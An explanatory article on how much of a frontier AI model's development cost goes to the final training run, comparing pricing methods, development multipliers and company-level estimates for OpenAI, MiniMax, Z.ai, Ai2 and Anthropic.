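# How much of the cost of developing a frontier AI model goes to the final training run

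## What the final training run is and how its cost is counted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train them on thousands of specialized chips over weeks or months. The final training run is the one that directly produces the released model. Outsiders can often estimate its cost from the number of chips and the length of the run, so most published "training costs" cover only the final run. Developers also pay for experiments, large models they abandon, training text generated by other models, and researchers. Estimates of the final run's share of development costs range from about a tenth to a little under half, partly because analysts include different costs in the total.

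### From first experiments to release

Researchers developing a new model first try out changes to the network's design, data or training method on small models that cost little to train. If a change helps, they repeat the test at several larger sizes and fit a curve, called a scaling law, that predicts the effect at full size. Nathan Lambert's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, describes the usual practice as thousands of runs on models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Researchers do this to spend as little time as possible at the largest sizes on ideas that fail. They often call these preparatory experiments "derisking runs".

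Developers also use computing to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a joint piece by the research group Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind, puts this cost at about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case. Some developers train a large "teacher" model first and have a smaller one imitate it, as Meta did with its Llama 4 models. Some big runs also produce disappointing models that the developer never releases.

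Then, in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, which follows, the developer refines the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to improve its reasoning and behavior.

The final training run is the pre-training and post-training that produce the released version of a model. Denain and Wu (2026) use this definition in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, and they count a base model's training once if a company releases both the base model and a fine-tuned version of it. The definition excludes derisking runs and abandoned models. Epoch AI usually also excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, even though the released model could not exist without it.

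When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, so it mattered little whether anyone counted post-training. By 2025 developers were increasing the compute they spent on reasoning training, one kind of post-training, about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI and its co-authors thought it could soon make up most of the total. Older estimates therefore need some care, because the main 2024 study of development costs excludes fine-tuning from the final run, while Denain and Wu include it.

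In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That rule is reasonable for estimating a model's capabilities from its compute, but it doesn't work for a budget, since a chip costs as much to run for a discarded branch as for a successful one.

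*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the development of Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters from the French laboratory Kyutai, using the laboratory's records of 3,534 separate training runs. Training the final models took less than 4% of the computing. Design work and the tuning of training settings took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes.

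That 4% is a poor guide to a frontier model, because Moshi is small and Kyutai was building a kind of system that hardly anyone had built before. For Moshi's conventional text component, the whole effort came to about 6.5 times the final training, compared with about 40 times for the main speech model. The list of expenses applies to other developers better than the percentages do.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

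The best-known cost figure for a final run is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek (2024) reported for its DeepSeek-V3 model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, and the later stages, including post-training, took about 124,000.

DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments", but many people read it as the price of building the model. The figure also omits the cost of developing R1, DeepSeek's separate line of reasoning models, although DeepSeek used R1's outputs to improve V3.

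In an Interconnects post, Lambert guesses that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments used two to four times the compute in the reported figure, and that the company as a whole was spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing. Lambert is an outsider and bases these estimates on how other laboratories work. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the recipe for a set of models called Tülu 3, and a tally like DeepSeek's would include only one of those runs.

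The rate of $2 an hour is also a choice. DeepSeek priced its run as if it had rented the chips, and a different rate would have changed the reported cost of the same work.

### Three prices for one run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of frontier training runs using several pricing methods. It defined a frontier model as one that was among the top ten in training compute when it was released.

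The simplest way to count the hardware cost is to take the full purchase price, which is the number of chips times the cost of each, including its share of the servers and network. A developer that buys its hardware needs this money before training starts.

The cost of cloud rental is the number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour) multiplied by an hourly price. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment where they could, because quotes they requested from cloud companies showed that large customers can pay well below the list price.

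Cottier and colleagues prefer to measure amortized cost plus energy. Hardware outlasts a training run, so the amortized cost is only the value it loses during the run, mainly because better chips keep arriving. They assume that value falls as fast as new chips improve in performance per dollar, a rate they put at r = 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip keeps 10^−0.14, or about 72%, of its value after one year.

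The calculation has two steps. The first gives the chip's value on the day training begins:

Start value per chip = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(r × age in years)

The second gives the loss during the run:

Amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term converts chip-hours into chip-years. The last term, r ln 10, is about 0.32. It is the annual rate at which an exponentially falling value drops at the start of a year, and the formula uses it to treat a short piece of the curve as a straight line. This causes little error for a run of a few months. Even over a full year, the approximation gives a loss of 32%, compared with 28% from the exact curve.

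Cottier and colleagues chose this form because they could estimate chip-hours more often than they could learn the number of chips and the length of a run separately. When a developer discloses neither, an analyst can calculate the chip time by dividing the run's total FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) by the chip's actual speed. That speed is the chip's peak speed times its utilization, the fraction of the peak that the work achieves.

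A hypothetical example shows how much the prices differ. Suppose a developer buys 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, including servers and networking, and a year later runs them all for 90 days.

- The purchase cost is 20,000 × $30,000 = $600 million.
- The run uses 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, renting them would cost about $86 million.
- Each chip is now worth about $21,700. The amortized cost is $21,700 × (43.2 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32, or about $35 million.

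Energy adds about $3.5 million to the $35 million, assuming each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws one kilowatt and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Writing off the $600 million evenly over four years, rather than along an exponential curve, would charge these 90 days about $37 million instead of $35 million, so the choice of curve makes little difference.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized hardware and energy cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was $40 million, while acquiring the hardware cost $800 million. Their estimates based on cloud prices were about twice the amortized cost on average across their frontier models. They expect cloud prices to overstate what frontier developers pay, since those developers usually own their training hardware or rent it under private agreements. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier*,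 which draws on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, that the record amortized cost of a training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

None of these figures is precise. For models trained on ordinary graphics chips, Cottier and colleagues consider their purchase estimates accurate to within a factor of two and their amortized estimates to within a factor of three or four. Chip prices and chip-hours are larger sources of error than the depreciation rate, r. Lowering r to 0.10 reduces the costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increases them by 10%. They also tested the method against OPT-175B, a Meta model whose training logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million. The simpler rental method came closer on this one model, giving $1.5 million, while the amortized method gave $700,000. The estimates also omit data center buildings and the purchase of training data.

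### Which price answers which question

GPT-4's cost could be given as $40 million, or as the $800 million that the machines cost. In *Report on Frontier Model Training*, written when GPT-4 was the only publicly acknowledged model of its class, Edelman argues for the larger kind of figure. Edelman counts the purchase of all the hardware needed for the run, plus operating spending such as salaries and power while the company designs and trains the model. The total for GPT-4 is about half a billion dollars. Renting the hardware for the final run alone would have cost about $60 million, but only for a customer who committed to renting it for far longer than the run. Edelman compares such a commitment to a mortgage because it lasts for roughly the useful life of the chips and leaves the provider with little of value at the end.

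Charging the full purchase price of the chips to one model overstates the resources used on its final training run, because the developer also uses the chips for other work. If it spends six months on tests, three on the final run and nine on serving customers, the full price counts the tests and customer service as training. The full price is still relevant to a lender or a newcomer, because someone who wants to enter the field must raise the whole sum before knowing whether the model will earn anything.

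Amortized cost is hard to estimate because nobody knows in advance what a used chip will sell for. The price depends partly on whether AI models turn out to be profitable. If they don't, the chips lose value just when the developer most needs to sell them. Chips also stand idle between jobs, and a developer may have to repeat part of a run. The amortized figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical cost.

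| Price | Invented run | GPT-4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | $35 million, plus energy | $40 million with energy (Cottier and colleagues) | What did the run use up, for a developer that keeps its chips busy afterwards? |
| Rental | $86 million | about $60 million (Edelman) | What would a customer pay for the same chip-hours? |
| Purchase | $600 million | $800 million (Cottier and colleagues); about $500 million (Edelman) | How much capital must a developer raise and put at risk? |

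### A share of what

A statement that the final run is "half the cost" means little until it names the total. Three totals matter in the published estimates.

Development compute is all the computing that goes into one model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation, fine-tuning and the final run itself. Cottier and colleagues estimate it by scaling up the final run's compute with a development multiplier. Total development cost is the dollar cost of that computing plus energy and the pay of research and development staff. R&D compute is all the computing a company pays for in a given period, across all its models, except for serving users. It includes work on models the company never releases. Denain and Wu use this total as the denominator, as does Epoch AI in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending.

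Suppose the developer in the example used as much compute on experiments as on the final run, paid its staff $40 million, and used $600 million of R&D compute in total that year, valued at rental prices. The final run is then 50% of development compute. At rental prices, it is about 41% of total development cost and 14% of that year's R&D compute.

If every chip-hour has the same price, the final run's share of development compute stays at 50% whether the developer rents or owns the chips. Its share of total development cost does change, because salaries stay the same when chip-hours get cheaper. Leaving energy aside, that share falls from 41% at rental prices to about 32% at amortized prices. Dividing the $35 million amortized cost by the $600 million rental bill would give 6%, but this isn't a valid share because the two amounts use different prices.

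## The estimate for single models: a little under half of development compute

For a single model, the final run's share of development compute is the inverse of the development multiplier, which is development compute divided by the compute of the final run. Cottier and colleagues give the multiplier a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. They treat it as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so its median is √(1.2 × 4), or about 2.2. The median share is therefore about 45%, with a 90% interval of 25% to 83%.

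### The case for a multiplier near two

Because developers test most ideas on small models, the final run is usually by far the largest job in the project. A hundred experiments that each use 1% of the final run's compute together use as much compute as the final run, which gives a multiplier of 2. To reach a multiplier of 4, a developer would need three hundred such experiments, or a few that are close to full size.

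The available accounts of real projects also point to a multiplier of about 2. Cottier and colleagues consider three of their four pieces of evidence representative, and those three give multipliers of roughly 1.5, 2 and 2.7. They come from organizations that worked in quite different ways, and each is weak evidence on its own.

The fourth, for OpenAI's GPT-3, gives only a lower limit. OpenAI trained several smaller versions alongside the main model. By the standard rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token, these took about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14% of the main model's compute, so the multiplier was at least 1.14. This counts only the models that OpenAI described in its paper, not failed runs or other experiments, and Cottier and colleagues think the true figure is almost certainly higher.

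The multiplier of 2.7 comes from BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience research workshop trained on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that the final run caused about 37% of the emissions from all the workshop's computing there. Cottier and colleagues attribute the other 63% to smaller models, but the workshop's own description also includes intermediate training runs and model evaluation. BLOOM was the first large language model project for Hugging Face, the company that launched the workshop, so its experiments may have taken more compute than an experienced team's would.

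The evidence for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match GPT-3, is one footnote. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) estimated that developing the model emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, and added that the total was "roughly 2× higher" with ablations, baselines and downtime. Cottier and colleagues take this to mean twice as high, though it could also mean three times as high. The footnote gives no breakdown. Meta largely copied GPT-3's design and training settings, which probably saved it many experiments that a new design would have required. But hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, wasting more time than a more reliable cluster would have.

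The last piece of evidence is a published estimate that Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole used one unit of compute for experiments for every two for training. Taken literally, this ratio gives a multiplier of 1.5. But "training" here includes retraining and some further tuning of settings, so the final runs' share must be below two thirds. The ratio also covers all of Meta's AI work, not just language models.

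None of this evidence comes from a frontier laboratory after 2022, yet Cottier and colleagues apply the multiplier to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. They chose 4 as the upper end of the interval because they judged that a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run. A multiplier of about 2 is therefore a reasonable estimate, given what outsiders knew in 2024, for models whose cost was mostly pre-training.

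### Adding the pay of research staff

Total development cost also includes the cost of researchers, engineers and their managers. Cottier and colleagues estimated this staff cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by multiplying the number of full-time workers by their annual pay and the length of the project. They left out operations staff and data center employees.

The estimate uses the contributor list in each model's paper to count workers. Many contributors work on a model only part-time, so the estimate assumes a workload of 5% to 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. For Gemini Ultra, it uses a different workload for each kind of contributor.

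They estimated pay by averaging figures from two websites that collect salary data, one of which supplied the pay of Google software engineers. Base salaries were $140,000–160,000, and they added 25–40% for taxes and benefits. Equity, meaning shares in the company, varied far more, from $35,000 to $490,000 a year. The median total package was $330,000. This figure is least reliable for OpenAI's early years, when the company's equity was hard to value.

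For GPT-3, the calculation uses 25 contributors at 20% of full time, equivalent to five full-time people. At median pay, they would cost about $1.65 million for each year of development. Hardware for the whole of GPT-3's development cost about $4 million.

The results for the four models, using amortized prices for the hardware, fall in these ranges:

| Part of total development cost | With equity | Without equity |
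|---|---|---|
| Research and development staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Epoch AI's web summary of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), puts the top of the hardware range at 67% instead of 64%, a difference too small to matter here.

Staff accounted for a similar share of development costs for GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Two models from one company are little evidence of a trend, and Cottier and colleagues warn against assuming it holds for later models.

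The 49% at the top of the staff range is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high. Its paper lists 941 contributors, more than three times as many as GPT-4's. The calculation uses a median workload of only about 1% for 428 of them, but even that may be too high.

The hardware estimate for Gemini Ultra may also be too low. Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, which cost it less than chips from an outside supplier. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate a price. For the fourth generation of TPU, they estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a market price of about $12,100 for a comparable chip, and took a middle value of about $5,200. If they had used the market price, their hardware estimate would have been 2.3 times as high and the staff share would have fallen from 49% to about 30%, close to the bottom of the range for the four models.

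### The final run's share of total development cost

Cottier and colleagues don't report what share of total development cost goes to the final run, but their medians imply one. If staff account for 29–49% of the total, computing and energy account for the other 51–71%. Dividing that share by the median multiplier of 2.2 gives about 23–32% for the final run. If equity is excluded, the same calculation gives 30–37%.

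These figures are approximate because dividing one median by another doesn't give an exact median. The 23% comes from Gemini Ultra, so the upper part of the range is the better guide to the other models.

A formula makes it easier to see what the share depends on:

Final run's share of total cost = 1 ÷ (development multiplier + staff cost ÷ cost of the final run)

At the medians, staff cost between 0.9 and 2.1 times as much as the final run. With a multiplier of 2.2, the formula gives the 23–32% above. If staff costs stay fixed, the share falls to 16–20% with a multiplier of 4 and rises to 30–48% with a multiplier of 1.2. The full range is therefore 16–48%, so the final run accounts for less than half of the cost even at the upper end.

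The price of computing affects the final run's share of total cost but not its share of development compute, where it cancels out. Doubling the price, which is roughly the effect of switching from amortized to rental prices, halves the second term in the formula and raises the final run's share of total cost from 23–32% to about 31–38%.

For GPT-4, the amortized cost of the final run was $40 million including energy, and the hardware cost over the whole development was $90 million. Cottier and colleagues obtained the $90 million by applying their multiplier to the final run, so the ratio of the two figures doesn't confirm that the final run takes a little under half of the compute. If hardware was 47–64% of GPT-4's total development cost, the total was roughly $140–190 million, and the final run's $40 million was 21–28% of it.

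### Developers that have published their records

OpenAI and Google have not published the records needed to test the multiplier. Two developers of open models have published detailed accounts of their compute use, but their models are much smaller than frontier ones.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, has done so twice. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers Ai2's OLMo models of up to 13 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The other account is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model.

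| Models | Total chip-hours | Chip-hours in final runs | Final runs' share | Development multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, up to 13 billion parameters | 1.65 million | about 970,000 | 59% | 1.7 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 437,760 | 276,480 | 63% | 1.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 18% | 5.6 |

The first two records fit the 2024 estimate and fall below its median. Ai2 did 813 development runs for the earlier OLMo models. About 70% of the runs' environmental impact came from work on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so much of the experimentation took place at or near the final size. The multiplier is 1.5 when measured by electricity instead of chip-hours. That figure counts several models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released as final runs. Counting them as development raises it to about 1.7.

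SmolLM3's multiplier also depends on what counts as the final run. Hugging Face counts 30 days on 384 chips as the main run, including occasional downtime, but its release announcement, *SmolLM3*, gives 24 days of training. If the other six days count as overhead, the final run's share falls from 63% to about 51% and the multiplier rises to 2. The rest of the budget went to more than 100 ablations and to a fault that made the team restart after training on a trillion tokens. The tally leaves out post-training. Hugging Face also started from a recipe that had worked for its previous, smaller model, and it advises developers without a proven recipe to expect much higher ablation costs.

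Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6 is well above the interval of 1.2 to 4. Under the log-normal distribution that Cottier and colleagues chose, the probability of a value at least that high is about 1 in 200. The 5.6 counts post-training as part of the final runs, whereas Cottier and colleagues count fine-tuning as development. Counting Olmo 3's post-training as development would raise its multiplier to about 6.2.

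Most of the difference comes from the stages after pre-training:

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Total chip-hours | Final runs' share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 32% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 2.5% | 40 |
| Post-training | 1.78 million | 8% | 13 |

For pre-training alone, the multiplier of 3.2 is still inside the 2024 interval. Mid-training is a short stage in which the model learns from a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. The final mid-training runs took only 62,000 chip-hours, but Ai2 used 2.4 million chip-hours on mid-training experiments and tests of data mixtures. In post-training, reinforcement learning used the most compute. The model has to write long answers before the training program can reward the good ones, and for the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 these answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Ai2 repeated this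 many times while it adjusted the rewards and settings, so more than 90% of the reinforcement learning compute went to development.

Morrison and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that development's share of compute rose from about 50% to 82% between the two generations. The 50% is a slip, because the 2025 study found that development had about half the impact *of the final training runs*. That makes its share about a third of the combined emissions, or 41% if measured in chip-hours. The real increase was therefore larger than they report.

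The Olmo 3 figure also excludes synthetic data, which Ai2 generated on a different kind of chip. Measured by emissions, the final runs' share is 19% without the synthetic data and 16% with it. The figure counts chip-hours rather than FLOP. If experiments use chips less efficiently than the final run, they perform fewer operations per chip-hour, so a count in FLOP would make development's share smaller. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the lower efficiency would make it even larger.

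Olmo 3 is small by frontier standards, which could inflate its multiplier. Experiments have to be big enough to give reliable results, so a developer with a small final run may spend relatively more on them. But SmolLM3 and the earlier OLMo models are smaller still and have much lower multipliers. Olmo 3's final runs weren't trivial either, taking a little over half as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for V3. At DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour, they would have cost about $3 million, and the whole project about $17 million.

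Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages. A project with only pre-training has one main cycle of experiments, but they count at least six for Olmo 3. Frontier developers now train reasoning models in several stages too, so the multiplier of 2.2 is probably too low for their recent models. We can't tell by how much from one small developer's record. Morrison and colleagues expect the multiplier to keep rising as developers add stages and use language models to automate the search for better training recipes.

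## The estimate for whole companies: a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute

The development multiplier covers the computing for one project. Epoch AI has also estimated the share of a company's R&D compute over a year that went to the final training runs of released models. That share was about 10% for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax.

The method's main advantage is that the total comes from company finances. A company's computing bill includes failed runs, idle chips and abandoned models, whether or not anyone wrote about them, whereas the 2024 study's total had to be inferred from a few old projects. Outsiders still have to estimate the cost of the final runs.

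### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

Epoch AI used reports in The Information and The New York Times of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024: $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users) and $1 billion on research. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI counted both as R&D compute. OpenAI owned little hardware of its own that year, so its payments to cloud companies cover essentially all the computing it used.

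The $1 billion research figure is one year's share of a larger bill, because OpenAI spread this cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the 2024 research bill $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. Final runs costing $500 million would be 10% of that total. They would be 12.5% if the cost were not spread at all (a $4 billion total) and about 8% if it were spread over three years (a $6 billion total), so the assumption matters fairly little.

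A more serious worry is that the figures come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a forecast. Citing leaked audited accounts, the journalist Ed Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's research and development expense for 2024 was $7.81 billion. That expense should include staff as well as computing, and R&D compute of $5 billion would leave $2.8 billion for everything else. Even if the whole expense had been computing, $500 million would be about 6% of it. The published totals don't separate computing from pay, so the $5 billion is plausible but unconfirmed.

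### The final runs of GPT-4.5 and other OpenAI models

Epoch AI counted the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. This period starts three months later than the spending year because developers usually train a model some months before they release it.

Most of the $500 million went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used for this model than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. It based the number of chips on satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another organization's estimate. It thought the run probably lasted from May to September.

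| Input | Low (10th percentile) | Geometric midpoint | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |
| Share of $5 billion | 3% | 8% | 24% |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits estimates that could be wrong by the same factor in either direction.

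The range from $130 million to $1.2 billion is wider than the evidence justifies, because its low end combines three low values and its high end three high ones. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are below their low values is 1 in 1,000. If each input is also treated as log-normal, the 80% interval for the cost is roughly $200–750 million, or 4–15% of R&D compute.

GPT-4.5 would have had to cost about $2.4 billion for final runs to reach half of OpenAI's R&D compute, which is six times the midpoint and twice the figure in the high column. The evidence that final runs took less than half of the spending is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 10% figure.

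One source of error is the price of chip time, because the $5 billion is based on OpenAI's reported bills while the $1.50–$3 is a general market range. If OpenAI paid less than $2.12 an hour, its final runs cost less than Epoch AI estimated and their share was below 10%.

The other $4.5 billion is what remains after subtracting the final runs, so it includes experiments, synthetic data, basic research and full-size runs for models that OpenAI never released. The data therefore don't quite establish the title Epoch AI gave its finding, "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", which it repeats in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. OpenAI's whole computing bill, including inference, was about $6.8 billion. If more than $1.1 billion of the remainder went to things other than experiments, then experiments took less than half of the bill. Three unreleased models as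 expensive as GPT-4.5 would have cost more than that $1.1 billion.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the 10%, because all of these uses are R&D, but timing could. The remainder may include final runs for models that OpenAI released after March 2025, and spending was growing so fast that the assumed delay matters. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year. At that rate, starting and ending the spending period three months earlier would reduce the total by about a quarter and raise the final runs' share from 10% to about 13%.

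### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 was the only case until MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts that included their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs, again allowing three months between spending and release.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
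| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Both Chinese companies publish most of their models, so Epoch AI's database has estimates of the FLOP used to train them. Denain and Wu converted these into dollars:

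Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They used the peak speed of the Nvidia H800, about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. They assumed a utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and for fine-tuning on examples, and a price of $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs about 12 million chip-hours and costs $26 million. Across the full ranges, it could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

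The formula also gives a rough check on OpenAI's smaller models. Epoch AI estimated 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 10^24–10^25 for GPT-4o mini and 10^24–10^26 for the video model Sora Turbo. At the midpoints of these ranges, the formula gives a combined cost of about $92 million, close to the $90 million left after subtracting GPT-4.5's cost from OpenAI's total. The three models would cost less if OpenAI used its chips more efficiently than Denain and Wu assume for the H800, which has slower memory and connections than the H100.

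To combine the uncertainties, Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges. In each of 50,000 draws, they picked one price and one utilization rate and applied them to every model, because a price that is too high for one model is probably too high for the others. Separate draws would have let the errors cancel out and made the result look too precise.

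The utilization figures are less consistent for reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time writing answers. The main text gives 5–20% for this stage, but the appendix gives 1–10%. Using the midpoint of the lower range instead of the higher one makes the same reinforcement learning about three times as expensive, so the choice of range could matter for models that use a lot of reinforcement learning.

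MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to $5–51 million, with a median of $18 million. They defend the median by noting that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and that companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%.

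Denain and Wu call the 12.2% a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but couldn't remove its experiments from the denominator. If Hailuo used a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, matching its share of revenue, the other models' final runs would be about 18% of the rest. If Hailuo is included and only the cost of Hailuo 02 is varied, from $5 million to $51 million, the share for the whole company ranges from roughly 16% to 48%. The upper end of the "tenth to a quarter" estimate therefore depends mostly on one video model.

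The spending totals are also uncertain. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months and the quarter before them, and both figures can't be right. For Z.ai, Denain and Wu give $216 million for the year ending in June 2025. The breakdown gives $183 million for the second half of that year, which leaves only $33 million for the first half. Z.ai's spending could have risen more than fivefold in half a year, but it seems more likely that the two calculations count different things.

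Totals that are too low would make these shares too high. For example, if MiniMax spent half as much in the last quarter of 2024 as in an average quarter of 2025, its share would be about 19% instead of 22.6%. Z.ai's total also covers only fees to outside computing services, so counting the hardware that Z.ai owns would lower its share as well.

All three figures are shares of spending rather than FLOP. If the rest of R&D achieved half the utilization of the final runs, a 10% share of spending would be an 18% share of FLOP.

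Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are a small sample. The agreement among the three estimates is still some evidence, because OpenAI's R&D compute was more than twenty times that of either Chinese company, and the totals come from different kinds of documents. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even companies that can learn from the leaders spend much more on experiments than on final runs. But the same research group estimated the final runs in all three cases, using similar assumptions about prices and utilization, so a mistake in those assumptions would affect every result.

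### Adding staff

Salaries reduce the final run's share further. In its breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives these amounts:

| | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Final runs' share of R&D compute | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs' share of R&D compute plus staff | about 17% | about 9% |

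The last row multiplies each company's share of R&D compute by the fraction of the combined bill that went to computing. For MiniMax, that is 22.6% × 142 ÷ 190. The results are rough because the shares and the spending cover different periods. The staff figures also include people outside research, such as sales staff. Counting only researchers would put MiniMax between 17% and 22.6% and Z.ai between 9% and 12.3%.

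A similar figure for OpenAI comes from dividing the estimated $500 million cost of its final training runs by the $7.81 billion of research and development expense in its 2024 accounts. The result is about 6%, although that expense may include costs other than computing and staff.

### Newer accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic spends much more than the two Chinese companies, but the available figures don't yet show what share goes to final training runs. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. A reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies another $2.7 billion for inference. Total expenses were $9.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. These were projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

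Anthropic has since applied to list its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, reports "compute and infrastructure" costs of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment added the third quarter. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives the nine-month totals as $18.808 billion in 2026 and $4.381 billion in 2025.

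These figures suggest that the leaked total for 2025 is about right. The leaked $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference add up to $6.8 billion, so the last quarter would have to account for about $2.4 billion. That is plausible because spending was rising quickly and had reached $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

The split between training and inference is harder to check, because the compute and infrastructure line combines the cost of serving customers with other computing. The 2025 split can't be applied to 2026 either. Inference took about 60% of revenue in the leaked figures, but 60% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be $19.9 billion, more than the entire line. Inference costs must therefore have fallen relative to revenue, but the total doesn't show by how much.

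Even with a split, the 2026 spending would be an uneven measure of how much compute Anthropic used. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the third quarter's $9.863 billion went to compute on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than comparable compute under its longer contracts. If Anthropic used the short-term compute mainly to serve customers, R&D would take a larger share of its chip-hours than of its spending.

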